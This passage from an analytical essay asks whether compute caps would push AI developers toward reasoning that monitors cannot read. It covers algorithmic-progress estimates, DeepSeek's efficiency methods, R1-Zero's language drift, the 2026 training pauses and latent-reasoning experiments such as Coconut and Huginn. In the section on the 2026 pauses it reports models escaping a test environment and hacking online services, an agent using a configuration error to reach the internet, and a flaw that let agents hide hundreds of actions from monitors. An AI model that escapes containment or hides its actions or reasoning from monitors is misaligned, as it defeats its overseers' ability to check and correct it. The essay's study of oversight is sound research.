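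| Same study, central estimate | 2.8× | 27 | 53 |
| Same study, fast end of interval | 5.3× | 17 | 33 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main estimate | 6× | 15 | 31 |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10× | 12 | 24 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 10 | 20 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 7 | 13 |

The calculation assumes that progress continues at its old rate while the leader stops advancing. Carlsmith expects the rate to fall if a pause significantly reduces both the amount of work on AI capabilities and the compute available for experiments. He adds that incentives could also change, and that AI systems that do AI research might raise the rate. The faster figures in the table depend partly on distillation, which a secret project could use only if it had access to a strong model.

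On balance, Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident that controlling compute would hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years. He suggests the coalition could tighten the limits as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²³ after three years to keep the same limit on capability. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it would have to fall to 10²².

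### Progress that needs larger runs

All these estimates come from a period when the training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year. If some of the measured efficiency gains came from that growth, a cap would slow further gains.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* removed improvements from small transformers one at a time and measured how much more compute each removal required. For most improvements, the increase was less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers, predicts that a modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured advantage was only 7.9 times.

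They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at an easy performance target to 29 times at a harder one. Extending these trends to the scale of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from the discovery that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they trained on. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6.

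Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with a factor of about 7, or roughly a fifth of all progress on a logarithmic scale, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts its share at 72%. If the higher estimate is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady series of new ideas came from the transformer alone, and its benefit grew as developers scaled it up.

The same models can seem to improve quickly or not at all, depending on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, become about 63% more efficient each year if researchers compare them with LSTMs and let the models grow along the historical trend. Compared with ordinary transformers, they stay about twice as efficient, so their measured rate of progress is zero.

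Under a cap, developers could no longer make further gains by scaling up, so faster progress would have to come from new discoveries. The paper concludes that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. This weakens the critics' argument that algorithms could advance as before under a cap, because the cap could make research less productive even if the research stayed legal.

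This result warrants caution because the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by modern standards, and the conclusions about 2023 depend on extending the trend across several orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out training data and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks better data explains a large part of recent progress, because models had improved over the previous year even though training compute hadn't grown much. Capabilities therefore rose that year under conditions resembling a mild cap.

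The two explanations have different implications for readability. Better data makes the current kind of model more capable without changing how it reasons. But if small refinements to the transformer add little and scaling is illegal, the largest remaining gains would come from a new architecture, and a company under a cap would have more reason to look for one. The evidence that a cap would slow research therefore also supports the fear that it would change its direction.

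### Which past discoveries a cap would have blocked

Researchers need compute to develop new algorithms as well as to use them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute was used to develop 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware.

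Many of the 36 innovations needed very little compute. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, with each model trained on a single machine with eight chips. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP is 250,000 times higher. Nine of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations, typically because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a full model.

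Barnett then asked how many of these innovations would have been possible under a strict cap. About half would have been possible under a limit on total operations equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. About half would also have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, a powerful Nvidia data-centre chip. Some innovations would have met one limit but not the other. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading the training of a large model across many chips, took very few operations to test but needed hardware roughly as fast as 50 H100s.

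He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the price of computing fell. If the trend continues to 2028, the typical innovation of this kind will need about 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Limits at that level might slow research, but they would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025, so a cap near the current frontier would leave plenty of room for experiments.

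Barnett's count includes only published successes, so it misses failed experiments, discoveries that companies kept secret, and many of the later, larger runs that confirmed an idea worked at scale. A cap might therefore have blocked more than he found. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so some innovations that appear to be out of reach might not have been. Barnett thinks scarcity could push researchers toward ideas that take less compute to develop and are more useful for small systems, which is step 2 of the redirection argument.

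The count also treats all innovations as equal, though a few have mattered far more than the rest. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't have just scaled them up from smaller versions. This seems to conflict with Barnett's figure for the transformer, but both can be true if inventing the transformer took little compute and finding out how good it was took years of larger runs.

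Small experiments can make an idea look better or worse than it would at large scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas look unremarkable until someone tests them with enough compute. A researcher under a cap might therefore invent an algorithm as important as the transformer without recognizing its value. Missing it would matter more to anyone hoping to break the cap, or to race ahead once it ended, than to a developer who obeys the cap and so couldn't use an algorithm that works only above it.

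### Whether more researchers could make up for less compute

If experiments became scarce, companies could put more effort into choosing and designing them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works. They describe research effort with a standard formula from economics:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

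K is the compute available for research, L is the labour of researchers and γ is the weight on compute. The important term is σ, which here means the elasticity of substitution, not the S-shaped function above. If σ is greater than 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is near 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels.

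One study used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to examine how the balance between compute and staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. Its basic model gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means compute and labour are good substitutes. If the two have equal weight (γ = 0.5) and a hardware cap removes 90% of a lab's research compute, research effort falls to about 46% of its previous level. The lab could restore it by employing 2.5 times as many researchers of the same quality.

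The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. It replaces K with the number of such experiments a lab can run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by the compute of its main training runs. The estimate of σ is then about zero. If the number of these experiments falls by 90%, research effort falls by 90% too, and hiring more people doesn't help.

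On this second model, the effect of a cap depends heavily on its form. A limit on the size of single runs fixes the denominator. Labs could keep buying chips for research, and could use the chips they had set aside for bigger runs to carry out more experiments at the full permitted size, so algorithmic research might speed up. A limit on hardware would not allow this. The critics' argument therefore applies most strongly to a cap on runs alone.

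The data are not enough to determine which model is right. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The authors didn't know how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a news report that gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong, because this assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant.

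Newer work adds detail to the theory but doesn't resolve the issue. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats shortages of human labour, experimental compute, training compute and inference compute (the compute used to run a finished model) as separate bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI could take over the work of human researchers, but deliberately leaves out whether a shortage of compute for experiments or training would slow that work. It does account for duplicated effort, so doubling the amount of research less than doubles the rate of progress. If a cap led thousands of people to pursue the same few efficiency gains, much of their work might overlap.

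The form of the cap matters even more when AI systems do the research, because they run on inference compute, which a cap on training compute doesn't limit. A company could respond to the cap by running many more copies of an existing model to look for better algorithms. This would help a lot if research labour is a good substitute for experiments. Otherwise, a lack of chips for experiments would hold up most of the copies' work.

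### Which savings would keep reasoning readable

Most of the methods with the best record of saving compute, including better data, small changes to the transformer, and distillation, leave a model reasoning in words. Reasoning models are an even clearer case. Epoch researchers estimate that the first ones reached scores on some science and maths tests that would otherwise have taken about ten times more pretraining compute. They did this by writing much longer chains of thought, which gave people more reasoning to read.

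Part of the rapid progress reported in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* comes from substituting inference compute for training compute. The paper scores reasoning models at their highest effort but counts only the compute used to train them, so a newer model can look more efficient because it takes longer on each answer. The figures are therefore a poor measure of total compute savings, but a good indication of what a developer could do if a law limited training compute but did not limit inference.

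Longer reasoning can substitute for training compute, but by rough estimates, matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. A company pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model, which adds to the pressure to cut spending on written reasoning. A hardware cap would increase that pressure because it would make chips scarce for running models too. A cap only on training runs favours readable reasoning more than a hardware cap does, though it does less to slow algorithmic research.

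Critics of a pause also expect research to move toward reinforcement learning. It is doubtful that this would save compute. OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, show how its score on a maths competition changed as the company increased the compute used for inference or for reinforcement learning. Using 100 times more compute for inference raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times more compute.

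Reinforcement learning at first seemed to offer large gains for little extra compute because developers had used so little of it. If it takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds compute equal to only 9% of pretraining. If it already takes as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests the company had reached that point. Under a cap that counted all training, a developer in this position could do more reinforcement learning only by cutting back on pretraining.

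Such a cap therefore gives developers little reason to scale up reinforcement learning as it worked in those models. Better methods could change this. Epoch AI points to research in which better algorithms made reinforcement learning improve performance faster as compute increased. Even then, much of the benefit in early reasoning models came from learning to use longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one case. These figures don't cover agents that learn without any human text.

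| Way to save training compute | Evidence on how much it saves | Likely effect on readable reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Better data and distillation | DistilBERT used about 3% of its teacher's compute | Little change |
| Small changes to the transformer | Less than 10× in total in small experiments | Usually none |
| Longer written reasoning | About 10× for early reasoning models, with higher running costs | More text to read |
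| More reinforcement learning | Poor returns once it rivals pretraining in size | Depends on whether the text stays in ordinary language |
| A new architecture | 352× for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, at 2023 scale | Unknown |

A new architecture (the last row) poses most of the risk, because it offers the largest saving and nobody knows what it would look like. The one major precedent, the switch from LSTMs to transformers, made reasoning more readable. An LSTM carries a hidden state from each word to the next, so it can in principle extend a line of reasoning without writing anything down, whereas a transformer has to pass long chains of reasoning through its text. Developers adopted the transformer because it trained better, and its readability was an accident. They could just as easily adopt a less readable successor for the same reason.

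## What developers did under real restrictions

Two recent episodes resemble a compute cap. Since 2022, US export controls have made it hard for Chinese developers to buy the best AI chips, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their training for safety reasons. If the redirection argument is right, developers in this position will work harder at saving compute (step 2), and the savings will make their models harder to read (step 3). Chinese developers found many ways to save compute, but the models they have released still mostly reason in words.

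### US export controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the US government barred Nvidia from selling the A100 and its faster successor, the H100, to China without a licence. The rule covered chips that could both do arithmetic and exchange data with one another quickly. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the arithmetic speed but had slower links. A year later the US banned those too, and Nvidia turned to a much weaker chip, the H20. The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers.

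These controls make compute scarcer in China but don't limit how much of it anyone may use. A developer can train for longer, buy Chinese chips or rent computers abroad. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek, the Chinese company that has published most about its methods, also bought about 10,000 A100 chips before the ban. DeepSeek was more like a firm facing higher energy prices, the usual case in research on induced innovation, than a firm under a cap.

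Even so, the gap in resources was large. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in under two months. The company put the run's cost at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### How DeepSeek saved compute and memory

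DeepSeek's models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network for each token. A learned gate sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks, called experts, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) explains. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, had 236 billion parameters but used only 21 billion per token. DeepSeek said V2 cost 42.5% less to train than its earlier 67-billion-parameter model, which used every parameter for every token. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's latest technical report, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, or about 3%.

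V2 also introduced a way to compress the model's working memory. When a transformer writes a token, its attention layers look back at the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, they store two lists of numbers for each earlier token, called its key and its value. In a long text this store, the KV cache, can take up a great deal of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's method keeps one short vector per token in each layer and rebuilds the keys and values from it when the model needs them. In V3, which has 128 attention heads, a standard design would store

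128 heads × 128 numbers × 2 = 32,768 numbers

per token in each layer. The compressed version stores 576, about 57 times fewer. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), earlier methods that shrank the cache by using fewer sets of keys and values didn't perform as well as full attention.

DeepSeek calls this method multi-head latent attention, where "latent" refers to the short stored vector. *LIMINAL* (2025) describes how V3 projects each token into a smaller space, stores the result, and projects it back to full size for the attention calculation. Despite the name, the method gives the model no new way to do latent reasoning, and the model still writes its reasoning one token at a time.

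V3 did much of its training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The shorter numbers take half the memory, and chips can multiply them about twice as fast, but using them introduces rounding errors. DeepSeek reported that these errors changed the model's training loss by less than 0.25%. V4 stores its experts' weights as 4-bit numbers. This saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic, because existing chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek thinks future hardware could do this multiplication about a third more efficiently.

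The newest savings come from sparse attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. In V3.2, released in 2025, a small component called an indexer, which takes little compute, first scores the earlier tokens. The main attention calculation then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores, which is 1.6% of a 128,000-token text. V4 also compresses the cache. Some of its layers merge the entries of neighbouring tokens and then select the most relevant, while others merge far more tokens together and attend to all the merged entries. At a length of one million tokens, DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needed, and that the smaller V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%.

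Cache compression and sparse attention mainly make a model cheaper to run, which a cap on training compute would not directly reward. They do help with reinforcement learning, because a model in that kind of training spends much of its time generating text. For pretraining, a rough comparison is possible with the 6ND rule, counting only the parameters that are active for each token:

- V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
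- V4-Flash: 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion tokens ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion tokens ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4-Flash beat the base version of V3.2, which was built on V3, on most benchmarks. By this estimate, V4-Flash used about a quarter less pretraining compute than V3. But DeepSeek also roughly tripled its compute for V4-Pro, to just under the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act. A company under a binding cap could have trained a model like V4-Flash, but perhaps not one like V4-Pro.

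### Cheaper attention and longer reasoning

None of these methods lets V4 carry reasoning forward without writing it down. They change which parts of the earlier text V4 uses, how compactly it stores them and how precisely it multiplies numbers. V4 also widens the channel that carries information between layers, but the information still moves only from lower layers to higher ones.

DeepSeek also explains in its introduction to V4 that it wanted more efficient attention because models now improve by reasoning at greater length, and the inefficiency of attention over long texts was holding this back. So one of the main purposes of the change was to let the model write more. V4-Flash, for example, comes close to the larger V4 model on reasoning tasks when it is allowed to think for longer.

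When working with tools such as a web browser, V4 also keeps all of its reasoning for the whole task. Its predecessor, V3.2, discarded its earlier reasoning each time the user sent a new message and had to reconstruct its approach to the problem. A monitor would therefore have a longer record to check, though DeepSeek made the change to save effort and improve results.

This evidence counts against step 3, at least for the kind of efficiency DeepSeek found. Critics of a cap are right that limited compute makes wordy reasoning look wasteful, but DeepSeek responded by reducing the compute needed for each word. Other developers might not do the same, and DeepSeek would presumably have used a method that reached the same scores with less compute if it had found one that worked.

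### R1-Zero and the price of readable text

Reinforcement learning threatened readability more than any of these efficiency methods. In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero and R1, two reasoning models built on V3. The company's earlier attempts to teach reasoning had relied on examples that took a long time to collect, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the argument of DeepSeek's paper. The researchers used no such examples for R1-Zero, which learned from reward alone.

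The reward had two parts. One checked whether the final answer was right, and the other checked whether the model had put its reasoning in the required place. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network as a judge because the model might learn to fool it. For each question the model produced a group of answers, and the training method, called group relative policy optimisation, compared them with one another:

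advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to produce similar text, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose 4 out of 16 answers are correct, and each earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The calculation doesn't depend on whether a person could follow the reasoning.

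The method greatly improved the model's answers. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the model's score on AIME 2024, a US maths competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from many attempts at each problem. But the reasoning was hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero mixed languages, and explains that the underlying model had learned from text in several languages, especially English and Chinese.

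To build R1, DeepSeek started with several thousand examples of long reasoning in a conversational style. Some came from R1-Zero itself, after human annotators had filtered and corrected them, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language:

language-consistency reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

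A chain of thought with 360 English words out of 400 would score 0.9 if the target language were English. The developers then ran further rounds of training to make the model a better writer and a more helpful and harmless assistant.

DeepSeek said the language reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance" but made the text more readable. This is a direct example of a safety tax, although DeepSeek accepted it to please users. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 in single attempts, compared with 71.0% for R1-Zero. R1 differed from R1-Zero in several other ways, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the language reward. They do show that a company short of chips and trying to catch up with OpenAI could accept some loss of performance for readability and still produce a better model.

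R1-Zero partly supports the critics, because it shows that a language model can drift away from ordinary prose within a single training run if developers reward only results. However, the researchers gave up written examples to save human labour, a choice that a developer with unlimited chips could also make, so a shortage of compute doesn't explain the drift.

The language reward also protects less than it may seem to. It counts words, so a model could get the full reward for fluent English that omits the real reason for its answer. DeepSeek's motive for using the reward was commercial. R1 shows its reasoning to users, who would complain if it switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence. A company that hides the raw reasoning from customers has less reason to keep it readable. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* asks whether a model might do better if it could think in any language, including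 computer code, and translated only what the user sees. A monitor reading the translation would see a cleaned-up version of the model's reasoning.

### Other Chinese developers, and rivals with no shortage

Other Chinese companies have also kept written reasoning. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, all released in 2025, can write long chains of thought before they answer. There is no public sign that any of these companies has since replaced written reasoning with latent reasoning in a leading model, though they may be experimenting with it privately.

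One efficiency measure deserves more attention from critics of a cap. Moonshot's Kimi Linear and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, both from 2025, replace three-quarters of the attention layers with layers that carry a fixed-size summary of the text from one token to the next. This saves memory because the summary doesn't grow as the text gets longer. It also restores a little of an LSTM's ability to carry a calculation forward without writing it out. Alibaba released a version of Qwen3-Next that still reasons at length in words, so the change hasn't made written reasoning unnecessary. But it shows how a developer looking only for efficiency could weaken the bottleneck that makes a transformer's reasoning visible.

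It is also hard to know how much of this the export controls caused. Meta could buy any chip it liked, but its Llama 4 is a mixture of experts too, according to *LIMINAL*. Meta's models also shrink the cache by having several attention heads share one set of keys and values. Every large developer wants cheaper models, so DeepSeek might have pursued most of the same ideas without the controls, perhaps less urgently. Supporters of step 2 would need evidence that the controls changed what Chinese researchers worked on, not just a list of efficient Chinese models.

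The Chinese experience is better evidence about restricting one country than about a worldwide cap, because Chinese developers had unrestricted rivals to learn from. American companies kept training larger models, and their results showed which methods were worth copying. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, four months before DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best closed models by three to six months on reasoning. A company in that position has little reason to gamble on an unproven design. If a cap applied to everyone, nobody would be ahead to copy from, and more companies might look for new designs.

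The controls also haven't lasted long enough to rule out a slower change. The V4 report says the model's efficient handling of long texts lays the groundwork for future approaches such as online learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it. A model that stored new knowledge in its weights might rely less on written notes. Online learning is only a stated ambition so far, and American companies without a chip shortage could pursue it too.

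### The training pauses of 2026

The second episode began in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and, as Forlini (2026) reported, four other services. OpenAI and Anthropic later paused parts of their own work four times, and each company chose what to pause and when to resume.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release; its largest planned reinforcement-learning run; many tasks involving Astra | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Two weeks for the models meant for release; until 28 August for the largest run |
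| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments; external cyber evaluations | Training outside those environments | Several weeks for the environments |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Security tests by teams of AI agents | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research and development | At least six weeks, from November to January 2027 |

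OpenAI paused in August to secure the environments in which its models train, extend its monitoring and gather more evidence that the models were aligned, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It was responding to the July attack and to early signs that Astra might be able to break into well-defended systems. None of its reasons concerned the amount of compute. Anthropic's August measures, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, were also aimed at risky training environments and tests.

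As OpenAI resumed work, its remaining restrictions were very different from a compute cap. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. A cap would have stopped the large run and allowed the small ones. Two days after that post, OpenAI began releasing Astra, which came from its biggest training run to date. For part of August, its researchers had been in a situation closer to the one critics of a cap describe, because the largest run was on hold while smaller-scale training continued. But the hold lasted only weeks and OpenAI presented it as temporary, so the researchers had little reason to change direction.

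There is no published evidence that either company used these pauses to look for new architectures or ways for models to reason without words. Their publications point toward more oversight. After the July attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Detectors first check the model's internal activity at every token. If they find something worrying, automated investigators examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. Heath (2026) also reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had moved resources toward safety.

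OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. If a cap on hardware fixed the amount of compute a company had for both, monitoring would take about a sixth of it (0.2 out of 1.2). OpenAI accepted this use of compute when it could still buy more chips. A company that couldn't might try harder to reduce it, and shorter or less detailed reasoning would give the investigators less to process.

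The September pause came after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws.

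Monitoring also had gaps, and readable reasoning is of little use if the monitor never receives it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards on its released products, but the groups hadn't checked the repairs.

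### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

Anthropic's latest delay is closer to a limit on large runs, because it postpones pretraining while smaller research continues. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. The company wants to improve alignment and protection against theft of the model's weights before starting pretraining.

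In the meantime, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from its reinforcement-learning, pretraining and inference teams, and more than 100 others are following, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Critics of a pause expect people who can't work on large runs to move into efficiency research or reinforcement learning. Here they moved out of both areas, but only because Anthropic wanted to slow down and told them to. A company that opposed a legal cap would be unlikely to do the same.

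The six-week delay may have little effect on how fast AI advances. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses his colleagues' forecasting model to estimate that it will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, about 5 to 7% of its length, because other research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports Amodei's view that smaller-scale research will make up for some of the lost time but by no means all of it. If Lifland is roughly right, step 1 matters a great deal, since a rule that stops large runs but leaves other research alone would delay dangerous capabilities very little. But his figure comes from a model of a short delay at one company, and a cap lasting years could have a much larger effect.

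Outsiders can't confirm that the delay happened as described. The newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins. The author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. New products also kept arriving, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Outsiders can't confirm claims about research direction either. If Anthropic had quietly put a team on latent reasoning in November, the public would probably not know.

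As of early December 2026, OpenAI has been training its frontier models again for two months, without internet access during training. Anthropic plans to begin pretraining in January at the earliest and will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready. It is also trying out a rule to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's CEO calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing it down. Anthropic's delay changes when its next run starts but doesn't limit the run's size, so it gives researchers no new reason to train the same model with less compute.

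## Experiments with language models that reason without words

The efficiency methods that DeepSeek and its rivals adopted left their models reasoning in words. Latent reasoning removes the words, so it is the most direct test of step 3, the claim that saving compute makes AI less readable. The best published latent-reasoning models now do nearly as well on school-level maths as models that reason in words. But these models are small, and they mostly save time or memory rather than training compute, which is what a cap would limit.

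### From a word to a vector

When an ordinary language model reasons, every step ends in a word. The network processes the text so far and produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. It converts this list into a probability for each token in its vocabulary and picks one token, which becomes the next input. A latent-reasoning model skips the conversion and uses the hidden state itself as the next input:

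- ordinary step: hidden state → probabilities → one token → next input
- latent step: hidden state → next input

A vector can hold far more information than a word. Huginn, one of the models described below, has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so each token conveys at most 16 bits (2¹⁶ = 65,536). Its hidden state contains 5,280 numbers, which take up 84,480 bits if each is stored in 16 bits. This is an upper limit, because much of that space may hold nothing useful. Still, a vector might represent two possible next steps at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one. Hao and colleagues add that most words in a chain of thought serve fluency and contribute little to the reasoning, yet the model spends almost as much computation on each of them as on the difficult ones.

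Latent reasoning is harder to train than reasoning in words, for two reasons. First, when a model learns from a written solution, every token is known in advance, so the hardware can process all the positions at once. In latent reasoning, each vector depends on the one before it, so a model with six latent steps needs six passes in sequence, and then a seventh for the answer. Second, people write down their reasoning in words, so there are no correct vectors for the model to imitate. It has to learn what the vectors should contain from whether they help it predict the text that follows.

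### Coconut

Hao and colleagues called their method Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought", and tested it on GPT-2. They dealt with the lack of examples by starting from written reasoning and gradually removing it. First they trained the model on maths problems with every step written out. Then they swapped the first written step for two vectors, the first two steps for four vectors, and so on, until six vectors replaced the whole solution. The training never required a vector to match the words it replaced.

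On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, Coconut scored 34.1%. GPT-2 scored 42.9% when trained to write out its reasoning and 16.5% when trained to answer immediately. Coconut used about 8 tokens and vectors per problem, compared with 25 tokens for written reasoning. When the researchers skipped the gradual training and used vectors from the start, the score fell to 14.4%, no better than answering immediately.

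Coconut did much better than written reasoning on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model must find a path through statements such as "every lempus is a sterpus", scoring 97.0% against 77.5%. Hao and colleagues thought the model was using the vectors to explore several paths at once. But in one of their own comparisons, a model that went through the same gradual training without any vectors scored 95.5%, which counts against this explanation.

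Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested the explanation more directly. They cut the latent reasoning short and found that on ProsQA and a similar set of puzzles, the models rarely needed any of their vectors to reach the same answer. They also trained models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning or after latent reasoning. With the same training data, latent reasoning scored within 0.4 percentage points of answering immediately on both sets of puzzles. On GSM8K, written reasoning beat latent reasoning by between 3.5 and 29.3 points. So latent reasoning's clearest early advantage came mostly from how the model was trained.

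### Looping the layers

Another approach keeps the written tokens but lets the model think for longer before each one. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, this way. Two layers turn the text into vectors, a block of four layers then runs repeatedly to refine them, and two more layers convert the result into a token. With 32 loops, the calculation passes through

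2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers

although the model stores the weights of only eight. Huginn can therefore take many more steps between one word and the next than an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters.

Huginn didn't need specially written examples of reasoning. The researchers trained it on ordinary text, code and maths, with a random number of loops for each batch. It was still hard to train. In the first large run, the hidden states of all the tokens became nearly identical and learning stalled. In the second, the model learned to ignore the loop, and its predictions were no better after 32 passes than after one. The third run worked after the researchers changed how the network rescales its vectors and lowered its learning rate.

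The finished model scored higher when it ran more loops, especially on harder tasks. On a test of difficult science questions, its score rose from 23% with four loops to 38% with 32. The researchers also trained a version without loops on the same data. After 180 billion tokens of training, the looped model scored 10.2% on GSM8K and the version without loops scored 2.2%. But the looped model had used many times more compute on each token, so this doesn't show that looping is efficient.

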